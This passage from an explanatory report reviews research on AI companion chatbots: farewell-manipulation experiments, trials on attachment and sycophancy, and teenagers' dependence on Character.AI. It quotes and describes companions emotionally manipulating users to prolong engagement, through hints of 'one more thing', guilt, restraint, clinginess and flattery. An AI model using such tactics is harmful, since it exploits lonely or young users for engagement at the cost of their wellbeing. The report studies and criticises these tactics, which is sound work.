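To test the effect on people, De Freitas and colleagues built their own companion, called Jessie, on GPT-4. In May 2025, 1,161 American adults, with an average age of 42, chatted with it for 15 minutes. The researchers then told them the required time was over and had them send one of three prewritten farewells. The app randomly assigned each person to receive an ordinary goodbye or one of five manipulative replies from the audit. Participants could then leave or chat for up to ten more minutes. They earned a small bonus for the extra time but did not know about it beforehand, so it could not have tempted them to stay.

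All five manipulative replies led people to stay longer and write more messages and words. The last column of the table comes from a separate experiment on whether people would want to quit an app that replied this way.

| Reply to the goodbye | Average messages sent afterwards | Average seconds spent afterwards | Intention to quit, 0–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary farewell | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
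| Fear of missing out | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |
| Restraint | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |
| Pressure to respond | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
| Premature exit | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
| Emotional neglect | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |

The fear-of-missing-out reply worked best by a wide margin. Jessie told the user it wanted to say one more thing before they went, without revealing what it was. On average, users sent 3.60 messages after this reply, compared with 0.23 after an ordinary goodbye, and stayed 82 seconds longer. The paper's figure of a rise of up to 14 times in messages is correct, but it makes the change sound larger than it was because the starting number was so low.

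Random assignment makes this strong evidence that the replies caused people to stay longer. It is weaker evidence that the replies kept people who wanted to leave, since participants were told to say goodbye and some may have been happy to continue. The experiment could also understate the effect, because users may respond much less to a plea from a chatbot they have known for 15 minutes than to one from a companion they have talked to every night for a year.

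The most effective tactic, however, worked even after a short chat. In June 2025, the researchers repeated the test with 1,160 people from a nationally representative American sample, comparing the fear-of-missing-out reply with an ordinary goodbye after either 5 or 15 minutes of chat. The tactic worked after both, with no detectable difference between them.

### Curiosity, anger and politeness

In the first experiment, the researchers also asked people how curious, angry, guilty and entertained they had felt just after Jessie's reply. They used these ratings in a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through a particular feeling. If the hint of one more thing makes people curious, and curious people send more messages, curiosity accounts for part of the increase.

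Curiosity helped explain why the fear-of-missing-out tactic increased time, messages and words. Anger helped explain why people sent more messages and words after all five tactics, but not why they stayed longer. Annoyed participants apparently sent a few quick protests and left. When Jessie grabbed one person by the arm, the person asked, "Are you threatening me?" Neither guilt nor enjoyment explained any of the increase.

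These explanations are less certain than the main result because the researchers randomly assigned the replies but not the feelings, which participants rated only after the chat had ended. The repeat experiment does support the explanation that people stayed because they were curious about what came next. Curiosity averaged about 68 out of 100 when Jessie hinted at something more, compared with about 51 after an ordinary goodbye. Participants' ratings of how much they liked the prospect of more conversation averaged about 57 in both groups.

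The researchers also read 250 conversations in which the participant had sent at least one more message after a manipulative reply. In three quarters of them, the participant again said they were leaving. Many were polite, including one who offered to come back after eight in the evening, even after the restraint reply. Some of the extra messages therefore came from people trying to leave without being rude to a chatbot, though a company that counted only messages would record them as a success.

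### When a clingy goodbye backfires

Participants in the first experiment had already shown signs of irritation. One posted a screenshot of Jessie's reply on Reddit, where other participants called the chatbot clingy or possessive and compared it to abusive former partners. De Freitas and colleagues followed up by showing 1,137 adults a short exchange from a fictional companion app and asking them about the app's maker. The control reply this time was a plain "Okay. That's all for now".

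The restraint and emotional-neglect replies provoked the strongest negative reactions. People who saw either one were much more inclined than the control group to quit the app and warn others about it, and more likely to think the company deserved to be sued. The average rating on suing was 37 out of 100 for restraint and 17 for the control. Pressure to respond made people more inclined to quit and to complain but did not affect their views on suing.

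Fear of missing out had no significant effect on any of these measures. Participants recognised it as more manipulative than the plain reply but did not seem to hold that against the company. The tactic that kept people longest was therefore also the least likely to drive them away. Customer annoyance might lead companies to remove messages in which a character grabs the user's arm, but it would give them little reason to remove appeals to fear of missing out. In the Harvard Gazette, De Freitas advised companies to reconsider using these tactics or to "consider maybe only using some of them".

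What people say they would do with a fictional app only roughly predicts what they would do with a real one, especially if they were attached to the character. A woman in Chen and Hiniker's study had decided to delete Replika after an exam because she no longer needed it, but the farewell conversation made her doubt her decision. A better test would assign different farewells to an app's existing users and count how many had left three months later. Companies could run that test with the A/B methods they already use.

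### Companions that seem to need their users

De Freitas argues in the 2026 paper on attachment that what users give a companion matters, as well as the comfort, attention and conversation they get from it, which discussions of attachment usually focus on. People have separate motives for seeking comfort when they are distressed and for comforting others. Humans and pets can evoke both, as can a chatbot that writes about its loneliness, while celebrities and treasured objects generally evoke only the first. Karpas (2026), in *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI*, a podcast episode with De Freitas among its guests, traces the idea back to the Tamagotchi, an electronic pet that children had to feed and look after.

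De Freitas calls the result "caregiving-system capture". When a companion's messages beg the user to stay, a user who leaves gives up a source of comfort and also abandons somebody who appears to need help. This could explain why a person might keep opening an app that no longer makes them feel better. It also suggests a different way companions might displace human relationships, in which the user gives a chatbot the care that friends or family would otherwise have received.

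Two of Chen and Hiniker's participants describe something close to this. One woman's companion kept asking whether she truly loved him, even though she repeatedly swore that she did. She came to believe that he felt alive only while they were talking and might need company more than she did. A man told his companion, played by ChatGPT, that he was tired of studying. In its reply, ChatGPT expressed a worry that he would stop talking to it once his life improved, and he immediately asked what was wrong.

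The farewell experiment fits the theory less well. "I exist solely for you, remember?" appeals directly for care, yet it increased engagement the least of the five tactics, and guilt explained none of that increase. De Freitas and colleagues had expected guilt to matter little because users had known the chatbot only briefly. That is reasonable, but it leaves the theory without experimental support in the longer relationships where it should apply.

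The 2026 paper makes two predictions that could settle the matter, but nobody has tested either yet. The first is that pleas for care should keep people talking more effectively if researchers first strengthen their attachment to the companion, for example through repeated conversations. The second is that if companion use reduces time with other people, feelings of responsibility for the chatbot should explain part of the reduction, even after accounting for the comfort it provides. The experiment that varied conversation length used only the fear-of-missing-out reply, so it didn't test pleas for care.

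De Freitas suspects adolescents would be especially vulnerable, along with older people who have lost the family members or pets they used to look after. If so, a company could keep comforting features, such as constant availability, and remove only the simulated distress when users try to leave.

### Which features have evidence behind them?

Many more features are suspected of keeping users talking than have been tested. *Dark Patterns in AI Chatbots* (Joshi, Adjagbodjou and Luria, 2026), a report for the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights nonprofit, lists 37 dark patterns that apply to chatbots. According to a summary published by the Social Science Research Council, the researchers started with hundreds of patterns from research on other technologies and kept those that were possible and relevant in a chatbot. The list is useful to auditors, but including a pattern doesn't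 mean that anyone has found it in a particular product or measured its effect.

The live tests at Chai and Meta compared whole models or ways of choosing replies, so they don't show whether any single feature keeps users talking. Evidence on single features matters for the Senate bills that would ban particular ones for minors.

The farewell experiments isolate single features, but they tested only adults and measured minutes, messages and words in one sitting, not dependence. Even daily use of a companion does not seem to become a habit for everyone. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) assigned people to use a companion chatbot or play word games every day for three weeks. Four weeks after the study ended, 65 people in each group answered a follow-up survey. In the word-game group, 40 had kept playing after the study and 26 were still playing. In the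 chatbot group, only 14 had kept using the chatbot and 6 were still using it. These people had not sought out a companion, so the result is weak evidence about those who become strongly attached to one.

In the table, "observed" means that researchers found the feature in a real product or users described it in interviews. "Only alleged" means that the feature does not appear in the audits or interviews described here.

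| Feature | Observed in real products? | Shown by experiment to raise engagement? |
|---|---|---|
| Notifications and unprompted messages | Yes | Not tested separately |
| Daily rewards and relationship levels | Yes, in Replika, Linky and Paradot | Not tested separately |
| Paywalled intimacy | Yes | Not tested separately |
| Streaks, badges and typing bubbles | Only alleged | Not tested separately |
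| Closing questions | Yes, in interviews and users' chats | Not tested separately |
| Early declarations of closeness | Yes | Not tested separately |
| Jealousy and staged quarrels | Yes, in interviews | Not tested separately |
| Fear of missing out at parting | Yes | Yes, with the largest effect and no rise in intention to quit |
| Premature exit | Yes | Yes, with no significant rise in intention to quit |
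| Pressure to respond and restraint at parting | Yes | Yes, but both raise intention to quit |
| Guilt at parting (emotional neglect) | Yes | Yes, with the smallest effect and a large rise in intention to quit |
| Ignoring the goodbye | Yes, rarely | Not tested |

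## Does heavy chatbot use make people lonelier or more dependent?

People who spend more time with chatbots tend to be lonelier and more dependent on them, but it is unclear whether the extra time is the cause, because none of the main trials assigned some people to heavy use and others to light use. Researchers instead varied how the chatbot behaved or what people discussed with it, and found that a friendlier chatbot makes people somewhat more attached to it and leaves them no better off after a month. The participants were adults, so the results may not apply to teenagers.

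### The MIT and OpenAI trial

In the best-known trial, researchers at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT, then running on GPT-4o, for at least five minutes a day for 28 days (Fang, Liu et al., 2025, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*). The participants' average age was 40, and 72% had never used a companion chatbot.

The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of nine conditions, combining three ways of communicating with three kinds of topic. People used text, a voice with a professional manner, or a more expressive and emotionally engaging voice. They talked about whatever they liked, a personal question set each day (such as what they were most grateful for), or an impersonal one (such as how historical events shaped modern technology).

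The trial used questionnaires to measure four outcomes: loneliness (on a scale from 1 to 4), socialising with family and friends (0 to 5), emotional dependence (1 to 5) and problematic use (1 to 5). The dependence questions covered distress at being separated from the chatbot and a feeling of needing it. The problematic-use questions covered excessive and compulsive use that does harm.

By the end of the month, participants were slightly less lonely on average, but they socialised slightly less. Because everyone used ChatGPT, the study cannot show whether ChatGPT or the time of year caused either change. Few people became dependent. After the first week, the average score was 1.45 for dependence and 1.20 for problematic use, both close to the bottom of the scale.

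The assigned conditions made small differences. Among people who spent the same amount of time with ChatGPT, those using either voice mode ended up less lonely and less dependent than those using text. People given personal topics were slightly lonelier than those who chose their own topics, but also less dependent, which would be surprising if intimate conversation caused dependence.

The comparison between voice and text is less reliable than it looks, because comparing people with equal minutes of use loses some of the benefit of random assignment. People with the engaging voice talked for an average of 6.2 minutes a day, while people using text averaged 4.4. Six minutes a day was therefore ordinary with the engaging voice, but someone who typed for that long was unusually keen for the text group. Hill and Valentino-DeVries, describing the same research, report simply that voice mode made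 no difference.

Time spent was more clearly linked to the outcomes. People who used ChatGPT longer each day ended the month lonelier, socialised less, and scored higher on dependence and problematic use, even after the researchers accounted for their starting scores. The most active participant averaged under 28 minutes a day, so "heavy" use in this study was modest.

### Which comes first, the loneliness or the chatbot?

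Participants decided for themselves how long to keep talking beyond the required five minutes, so this last result is a correlation. Longer conversations may have made people lonelier, lonelier people may have wanted longer conversations, or something else may have caused both. Suppose a woman loses her job in the second week. She has more free time, talks to ChatGPT for longer, and misses her colleagues. Adjusting for loneliness at the start of the month wouldn't correct for this, because her score was normal then.

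Following people for longer helps a little, because researchers can check which change came first. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* reports on more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries, whom researchers surveyed four times over a year. When people used chatbots more for company, they tended to report more loneliness later on a single question about emotional isolation. On a broader and more stable measure of social connection, people who felt less connected went on to use chatbots more, but chatbot use did not significantly predict a loss of connection. Elizabeth Dunn, a psychologist who worked on the study, says in the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips* that the first finding is more surprising. It is also less certain, because it depends on which measure of loneliness the researchers use, and the abstract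 calls the analyses exploratory.

*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) has a similar weakness. The study surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and reached 439 of them again about a year later. People who were heavily engaged at the start tended to remain so. Those who were heavily engaged at the second survey spent less time with other people in person, and those who spent less time with other people had lower wellbeing. Because the second survey measured all three at once, it can't show whether heavy use reduced human contact and therefore wellbeing, or whether unhappy people stayed at home and turned to Character.AI. Engagement at the start had no direct link with wellbeing a year later. Nearly two thirds of the original users had dropped out by the second survey, and they may have fared differently.

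Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) summarises another Stanford study, which found lower wellbeing among people with few social contacts who sought emotional support from companions. The companions may have harmed these users, or unhappy people with few friends may be more likely to look for a companion.

### Varying how friendly the chatbot is

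Researchers can avoid this problem by randomly assigning people to different chatbots. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, built a model whose friendliness they could turn up or down. At the high end, which they call relationship-seeking, it joked, expressed emotions, claimed to have had experiences, and wrote as though it were invested in the user. At the low end, which they call relationship-avoiding, it was cold and formal.

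The method changes a language model's activations, the long lists of numbers that represent text as the model processes it. The researchers trained another list of numbers, a steering vector, on pairs of replies, one relationship-seeking and one not. At one layer of the model, they replaced the activations *a* with *a* + λ*v*, where *v* is the steering vector. A positive λ makes relationship-seeking replies more likely, a negative λ makes them less likely, and a λ of zero leaves the model unchanged.

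Written instructions would have been simpler, but users can override them through conversation. When the researchers simulated users who asked the chatbot to change its manner halfway through, models following written instructions shifted by about 4 points on a 10-point scale of relationship-seeking, while the steered model shifted by less than a quarter of a point.

In the main trial, 2,028 British adults signed up to talk to one of five versions of the model, with λ from −1 to +1, for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers also randomly assigned them to discuss either their own emotional lives or British government policy, and gave half a model that remembered earlier conversations. A separate group of 1,506 people had only one session and answered questions again a month later.

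The table compares people who had the relationship-seeking versions with people who had the relationship-avoiding ones. The scales run from 0 to 100, except for the two health measures.

| Outcome | Difference with relationship-seeking models |
|---|---|
| How engaging the model was | +7.4 |
| How likeable it was | +5.4 |
| How helpful it was | No clear difference |
| Feeling understood by the model | +10.3 |
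| Sadness that the week's conversations had ended | +6.0 |
| Reliance, such as wanting to discuss problems between sessions | +2.7 |
| Comfort with sharing personal information | +2.5 |
| Likelihood of seeking AI companionship in future | +5.8 |
| Emotional health after a month | No clear difference |
| Social health after a month, including loneliness | No clear difference |

Because the assignment was random, this is good evidence that a chatbot's manner affects how attached people become, though the effects are modest. Engagement and attachment peaked at a λ of 0.5 and fell at 1, where people seem to have found the chatbot's manner excessive. The researchers scored 100 models released from 2023 to 2025 on the same scale, and the typical 2025 model scored about 0.3, fairly close to the peak.

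The trial can't completely isolate the effect of friendliness, because raising λ also made the model much more sycophantic in tests. Some of the attachment may have come from hearing agreement rather than from the jokes and expressions of emotion.

People who discussed their emotional lives with a chatbot for a month ended up in slightly worse emotional health than people who discussed government policy. But they were no worse off than people who had only one session, whereas the policy group was better off. Kirk and colleagues therefore suspect that emotional conversations took the place of something more useful rather than doing direct harm. The comparison with people who had one session is weaker than the others because participants were not randomly assigned to the studies.

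### Wanting a companion more while liking it less

Addiction researchers distinguish between liking something, which means getting pleasure from it, and wanting it, which means feeling driven to seek it out. The two usually go together, but a gambler may get little pleasure from slot machines and still feel compelled to play them. Kirk and colleagues looked for early signs that liking and wanting were diverging. They measured liking by ratings of how likeable and engaging the model was, and wanting by sadness at the end of each week's conversations.

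In the first session, people rated the relationship-seeking models 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones. By the twentieth session, the gap had shrunk to 4 points, partly because people tired of the relationship-seeking models and partly because they warmed to the others. Sadness at the end of the week rose in every group, slightly faster with the relationship-seeking models, and people felt less and less understood.

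Most of the rise in sadness came in the final week, when participants were about to lose access to the model. This could be a sign of dependence, but they may also have been sad that something enjoyable was ending, since 93% said they had enjoyed the study. The trial did not test whether anyone had tried to stop and failed. The researchers let participants spend a little of their own time saying goodbye to the model, and 44% did. Participants were about twice as likely to say goodbye after a month as after a single session. As in the farewell experiments, some of this was probably politeness.

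The researchers also sorted participants by whether their liking and wanting had gone up or down. For 23%, wanting rose while liking fell, which Kirk and colleagues call a signal of dependency formation. That number isn't alarming on its own, because random drift in both ratings would have put about a quarter of people in each of the four groups. The comparison between models is more informative. For every 23 people who talked to a relationship-seeking model instead of a relationship-avoiding one, about one more person showed the pattern. When relationship-seeking models were combined with emotional topics, the figure was one in 11.

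A friendly chatbot probably makes some people want it more than they enjoy it. It is unknown how many of them would later have trouble giving it up. Four weeks of short weekday sessions is a mild exposure compared with the hours some companion users spend each day.

### Who people turn to afterwards

A chatbot could also change whom people confide in. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence*, examined answers from the 981 people in the MIT and OpenAI trial, who had said at the start and end whether they would rather talk to a human or an AI about personal issues. Among those assigned personal topics, preference for a human fell by 10.3% and preference for an AI rose by 11.6%. The shifts were somewhat smaller among people who chose their own topics and negligible among those assigned impersonal ones. The researchers had assigned the topics at random, so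 personal conversation probably caused the shift, even though ChatGPT had no instructions to provide emotional support.

Yet the people assigned personal topics were less dependent at the end than those who chose their own. Both results can be true, because someone can become more willing to take a problem to ChatGPT without finding the chatbot hard to give up.

In two experiments reported in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026), talking to an AI made people more willing to choose one next time, even if they had originally wanted a human. Participants recalled an emotional experience and chose whether to discuss it with an AI or another participant, but the researchers assigned partners at random for a five-minute text chat. Only people who had chosen the AI rated its support above a human's. Both papers measure what people say they prefer, and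 the researchers didn't track whom participants later turned to for support.

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, studied how chatbot use affects existing relationships. In their main trial, 1,364 Americans either used no chatbot or discussed personal matters with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging one every other day for three weeks. People with the sycophantic chatbot ended up less satisfied with their real social lives than people with the neutral one, at 5.51 against 5.70 on a 7-point scale. The difference is small, and the researchers had listed satisfaction as an exploratory measure. People with the sycophantic version spent just as much time with others, but came to feel almost as well understood by the chatbot as by the people they knew. When another 500 people tried all three versions, 55%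 wanted to continue with the sycophantic one, a preference that training on users' ratings would reward. Their main reasons were that it was easy to talk to and made them feel understood.

Memory seems to matter less than one might expect. In *Tailored to you*, a Google DeepMind study by Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), 992 people sought relationship advice from a chatbot on five consecutive days. Some used a chatbot that remembered previous sessions, some used one that had their answers to a long questionnaire, and the rest used one that had no information about them. Repeated conversation affected how close people felt to the chatbot more than either kind of personal information did. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, memory also had little effect on most outcomes, although people noticed it and came to see the model as slightly more of a friend. Shi and colleagues want regulators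 to limit how much a chatbot remembers from emotional conversations because, they argue, memory speeds up attachment. These two trials give that proposal little support, though neither lasted long enough to test the effects of years of shared history.

### Can companions relieve loneliness?

The strongest evidence that AI companions can reduce loneliness comes from *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, by De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues (2024). *Can AI make us less lonely?*, the researchers' article for the Greek newspaper To Vima, describes an experiment in which about 1,100 people rated their loneliness from 1 to 100 every day for a week. Those who talked daily to a companion built for the study reported an average drop of 16 points. The journal version of the paper (2026) reports another experiment, in which a companion relieved loneliness about as well as interacting with another person.

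Longer trials have been less encouraging. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, the three-week comparison of Replika with word games, Replika had no significant effect on loneliness, social health or relationships. In a two-week trial described in UBC Psychology's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness*, 296 first-semester university students either texted another student they didn't know, chatted with a supportive AI friend called Sam, or wrote a one-sentence journal entry each day. Only those who texted another student became less lonely. Chatting with Sam worked no better than keeping the journal, even though Sam expressed more empathy than the human partners.

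Differences in how the studies measured loneliness probably explain much of the disagreement. A daily rating records how lonely someone feels at that moment, while the longer trials used a standard questionnaire about feelings such as being left out or lacking companionship, and an enjoyable chat is unlikely to change those answers. The students' results fit this explanation, because chatting with Sam did improve their mood compared with writing in the journal. The comparison groups also differed. Many pleasant activities could make someone feel less lonely than doing nothing in particular, so it is harder to show a benefit when a companion is compared with word games or a fellow student.

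Isolated people could still benefit more than the students in that study, who had plenty of chances to meet others. Dunn, the study's senior author, thinks companions might be more valuable for people such as isolated older adults, but the evidence for that group is thin. *Effectiveness of AI-based conversational and socially assistive agents in older adults* pools three trials with 190 people in total and finds no statistically significant reduction in loneliness. The estimate is too uncertain to rule out either a very large benefit or a large harm.

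### How relief and dependence can go together

A companion can make someone feel better every evening and still leave them worse off after a year. A man who has just moved to a new city might come home lonely, talk to a companion for an hour, and go to bed feeling better. If he had stayed lonely, he might have called his brother or joined a football team. The next evening he is lonely again, and he now knows that the companion helps. An experiment that measured his mood before and after each chat would show an improvement every time, even if he had made no friends by the following spring.

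Some of these steps have stronger evidence than others. Evidence from random assignment supports the claim that chatting brings relief, though Kirk and colleagues found that people felt better just after talking to a relationship-seeking model but that this effect shrank over the month. Some experimental evidence also suggests that a chat reduces the urge to talk to somebody else. In one of the experiments by Ibrahim and colleagues, people who had discussed a personal problem with a sycophantic chatbot were more likely than those who had used a neutral one to feel they had already talked about it enough. They also expected that making a friend or relative understand would take more effort. Work by Shi and colleagues suggests that people become more willing to go back to the AI.

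The evidence is weakest for the last step, in which people see less of each other and become lonelier. The Character.AI survey is consistent with it but can't establish the direction of causation. The three-week trial of sycophantic chatbots found no reduction in time spent with other people. In the word-game trial, Replika users reported a stronger desire for social contact than the control group after one and two weeks, but the difference had disappeared by the third. *Human-like conversational agents as social partners*, a 2026 review, similarly treats dependence and the displacement of human contact as documented in some groups of users but not yet measured across the whole population.

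### How many ChatGPT users are strongly attached?

OpenAI has data on far more people than any trial has included. In October 2025, it estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's users in a given week show signs of "potentially heightened levels of emotional attachment", according to Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis*. That is about 1.2 million people, based on Dataconomy's (2025) figure of more than 800 million weekly users at the time. OpenAI's figure for messages is 0.03%, or about one in 3,300, according to DIGIT.

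That number could be far too high or far too low. OpenAI has to infer attachment from conversations, and because such attachment is rare, small errors could badly distort the estimate. If its method wrongly flagged one user in a thousand, it would produce 800,000 false cases. It would also miss anyone who depends on ChatGPT but never writes anything that shows it. The estimate is weekly, so the number of people affected at some point in a year could be much higher. Some of the people counted may be fond of ChatGPT but able to stop using it.

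An ordinary trial can reveal little about the most attached users. At the estimated rate of 0.15%, a random sample of 981 ChatGPT users would include one or two of them. Even if a chatbot were seriously harming them, the average for the whole group would hardly change.

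## Are teenagers becoming dependent on AI companions?

Some teenagers are clearly dependent on AI companions, by their own accounts. They describe deleting Character.AI and reinstalling it when they feel low, skipping classes to chat, and crying when a favourite character disappears. Nobody knows how common this is, because the most detailed studies use posts by people who went online to describe a problem. It is also unclear how often the companion causes the trouble. The little research that has followed adolescents over time suggests that distress tends to come first.

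### Six signs of behavioural addiction

Researchers often assess problem gaming and social media use with psychologist Mark Griffiths's components model, which lists six signs of behavioural addiction. A 15-year-old with all six would think about her AI companion through most lessons (salience) and open the app to calm down after arguments at home (mood modification). She would need three hours to get the comfort that half an hour used to give her (tolerance), and she would feel anxious when the app was down (withdrawal). Her schoolwork and friendships would suffer (conflict), and she would reinstall the app within a week every time she deleted it (relapse).

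Conflict, withdrawal and relapse are stronger evidence of a problem than the other signs because they involve harm, distress or a failed attempt to stop. The other signs can also accompany a healthy interest. A girl in the school play may think about it all day, rehearse longer each week and come home happier, and nobody would worry about her. Withdrawal is a sign of dependence and relapse is a sign of compulsive use, but mood modification alone may only be emotional reliance.

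### What teenagers wrote about Character.AI

*Understanding Teen Overreliance on AI Companion Chatbots Through Self-Reported Reddit Narratives* (Namvarpour, Brofsky and colleagues, 2026) applied the model to 318 posts from the Character.AI forum on Reddit, dating from January 2023 to April 2025, before the company ended open-ended chat for minors. The team searched for words such as "addict", "obsess", "craving" and "quit", used a language model to find posts by 13- to 17-year-olds, then removed irrelevant posts by hand. Most of the 291 users contributed a single post.

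One researcher coded all the posts, and a post could receive several codes. The table gives the main ones.

| Component | What the posts described | Number of posts |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict | Frustration at their own use and at being unable to stop | 60 |
| Conflict | Putting Character.AI before everything else | 40 |
| Salience | Attachment to characters | 43 |
| Salience | Obsessive use | 30 |
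| Salience | Losing relationships and becoming more isolated | 24 |
| Withdrawal | Distress or anger at changes to the site | 22 |
| Withdrawal | Still thinking about characters after quitting | 5 |
| Relapse | Quitting and coming back | 15 |
| Tolerance | Casual use that became serious | 13 |
| Tolerance | Needing more time or deeper engagement | 5 |
| Mood modification | Using characters to feel better | 13 |

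One teenager in these posts skipped classes to use the app and spent every break and lunch on it. Another lay in bed skipping meals, and a third gave up drawing and writing fan fiction. One stopped answering the friend who had introduced them to Character.AI. A weekly screen-time report showed 89 hours, or nearly 13 hours a day.

Relapse and withdrawal appear less often. Only 15 posts describe quitting and coming back, even though the search terms favoured posts about quitting. Most of the withdrawal posts are about updates that removed or restricted characters, and fans of a cancelled television series might write something similar. But these counts could be too low, since a teenager asking for advice on a forum has no reason to list every symptom. Some posts are hard to dismiss as fandom, such as one from a teenager who was afraid to sleep in case a character they called their lover was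 gone by morning.

Namvarpour and colleagues conclude that teenagers started using the app mainly for emotional support. Among the posts that gave a reason, 39 mentioned coping with stress or other difficulties, 24 loneliness and 13 mental health support, while 10 mentioned creativity and 8 entertainment. But most posts gave no reason, and a search for "addict" would rarely find people who only ever used the app for fun.

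### How they stopped

Many of the teenagers wanted to stop because they had realised the app was harming them, and in 36 posts they asked for advice on quitting. In another 18, they described using it less once they had new friends, a relationship or other things to do. One lost interest in romantic role-play after getting a boyfriend. In 17 posts, teenagers said stricter content filters had made the app too dull or annoying to keep using. Others reacted to the restrictions by mourning the characters they had lost or looking for a similar site.

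*The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) examines what helps people quit. It uses Reddit posts from users of any age, 79 of which judged a method the writer had tried. Cutting down or stopping helped in 13 cases and failed in 15. People absorbed in role-play did better by replacing it with writing, drawing, gaming or another hobby, which helped in 18 of 19 cases. Making real connections helped all four people who were attached to a companion but none of the three role-players. The numbers are tiny, and people who quit successfully may be more likely to post about it, but the pattern makes sense because someone who misses inventing stories needs a different replacement from someone who misses being loved.

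Character.AI's design could also make leaving harder. Shen and colleagues reproduce a message that the app showed users who tried to delete their accounts, warning that they would lose "the love that we shared". The message was part of the app's interface, not text generated by a character.

### A wider search of Reddit

A larger study from September 2026, *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (Namvarpour, Chang and Razi, 2026), narrowed 895,600 posts from 260 Reddit communities to 3,930, which yielded 17,053 quotations. The researchers used a language model to identify posts that probably came from teenagers, partly from references to school and parents. In a test on 1,000 posts, the researchers' labels matched about 95% of the model's teenage labels, but nobody verified the writers' ages.

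In 1,730 of the posts (44%), the writers described problems caused by dependence, such as guilt, shame, trouble at school or loss of control. This doesn't mean that 44% of teenage users have these problems, because the researchers searched for signs of attachment and overuse and instructed the model to prioritize quotations about dependence, distress and difficulty stopping.

The individual accounts are more informative than the totals. One user had a panic attack after waking up to find the site unavailable, which is much stronger evidence of withdrawal than annoyance at an update. Another felt guilty about pursuing someone at school because it seemed to hurt the chatbot, despite knowing it was not real. This fits De Freitas's view that users can feel a need to care for companions as well as become attached to them. It also suggests that reminding users that a character is artificial may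 not be enough to loosen an attachment, since this teenager already knew.

### What parents notice

Forums devoted to companion apps attract committed users. Berkane and colleagues avoided some of that bias by using two general forums for teenagers, where casual users and sceptics also post. They compared 1,489 posts by teenagers about AI companions with 139 from parenting forums.

| What the post mentioned | Teenagers' posts | Parents' posts |
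|---|---|---|
| Attachment or dependence as a risk | 19% | 16% |
| Sexual or age-inappropriate content as a risk | 6% | 47% |
| Emotional support as a benefit | 27% | 5% |

Teenagers raised dependence about as often as parents did, and more often than any other risk. One described a session of about forty hours over two days without sleep or food. But teenagers mentioned emotional support as a benefit even more often than dependence.

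Berkane and colleagues think parents mostly notice what leaves a visible trace. A father can see that his son is awake at two in the morning, and he can spot sexual messages if he reads the chat log, but a conversation about a fight with a friend looks like any other. The rules parents described follow the same pattern. Of their posts, 39% mentioned restricting use and 37% mentioned supervising it, but only 3% mentioned using the chatbot with the child.

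The explanation is plausible, but the parents and teenagers came from different families. Parents may also be more likely to post after finding explicit messages, which would inflate the 47%. *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents* (McBain, Cantor and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence that parents miss emotional use. The November 2025 survey covered 1,009 Americans aged 12 to 21 from a nationally representative panel. Of those who had asked a chatbot for mental health advice, 63% had told nobody, and only 16% had told a trusted adult such as a parent, teacher or doctor.

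### Do teenagers prefer a chatbot that claims to care?

Kim, Xie and Yang (2025), in *I am here for you*, tested how a chatbot's style affects its appeal. They recruited 284 pairs of American parents and children aged 11 to 15. Everyone read two short conversations, generated with GPT-4.5, in random order. In each, a student is upset because classmates ignored their ideas for a group project, and the chatbot encourages the student to talk to the classmates.

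The relational chatbot claims to care and ends with a promise: "I've got your back no matter what happens." The transparent chatbot is also supportive, but it says that AI does not have feelings and refers to how students generally feel.

Among the 253 children who chose a chatbot or liked both equally, 67% preferred the relational one and 14% the transparent one. Another 27 children didn't want to chat with either. Parents also preferred the relational chatbot, but less strongly, at 53% to 29%. On a five-point scale, children rated emotional closeness at 3.62 for the relational chatbot and 2.83 for the transparent one. They also found the relational chatbot more human-like, likeable and trustworthy.

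Kim and colleagues report that the children found the two styles similarly helpful, which would mean that a company could reduce closeness without making its chatbot less useful. The evidence for similar helpfulness is weak, because average helpfulness was 4.29 for the relational chatbot and 3.88 for the transparent one. That gap was wider than the gap in trust, although only the trust gap was statistically significant in the researchers' models.

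Adolescents who preferred the relational style were more anxious and stressed than those who preferred the transparent style, and their parents rated their family relationships as worse. Their friendships were also worse than those of adolescents who liked both styles equally. The paper calls them socially and emotionally vulnerable, which is rather strong, since their average anxiety score was 51.3 on a scale where the reference population averages 50. The difference between the groups arose mostly because those who preferred the transparent style, of whom there were only 35, averaged 44.9. Depressive symptoms did not differ significantly between the groups.

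Boys rated the relational chatbot more highly than girls did. In *How Teens Are Using AI to Learn, Create, and Connect*, Bickham, Schwamm and colleagues (2026) similarly found that 46% of American boys who had used chatbots saw them as a potential friend, compared with 33% of girls. But in McBain and colleagues' survey, girls and young women were more likely to have asked a chatbot for mental health advice, so the sexes may differ more in what they want from chatbots than in how much they rely on them.

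The experiment shows which style appeals to young adolescents, but it does not show which style makes them dependent. The children read somebody else's conversation for a few minutes and never talked to either chatbot. The student's lines also differ slightly between the two conversations, so the chatbot's style was not the only thing that changed. Kirk and colleagues' month-long trial of friendlier and colder models is much stronger evidence about attachment, but all its participants were adults.

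### Does the distress come first?

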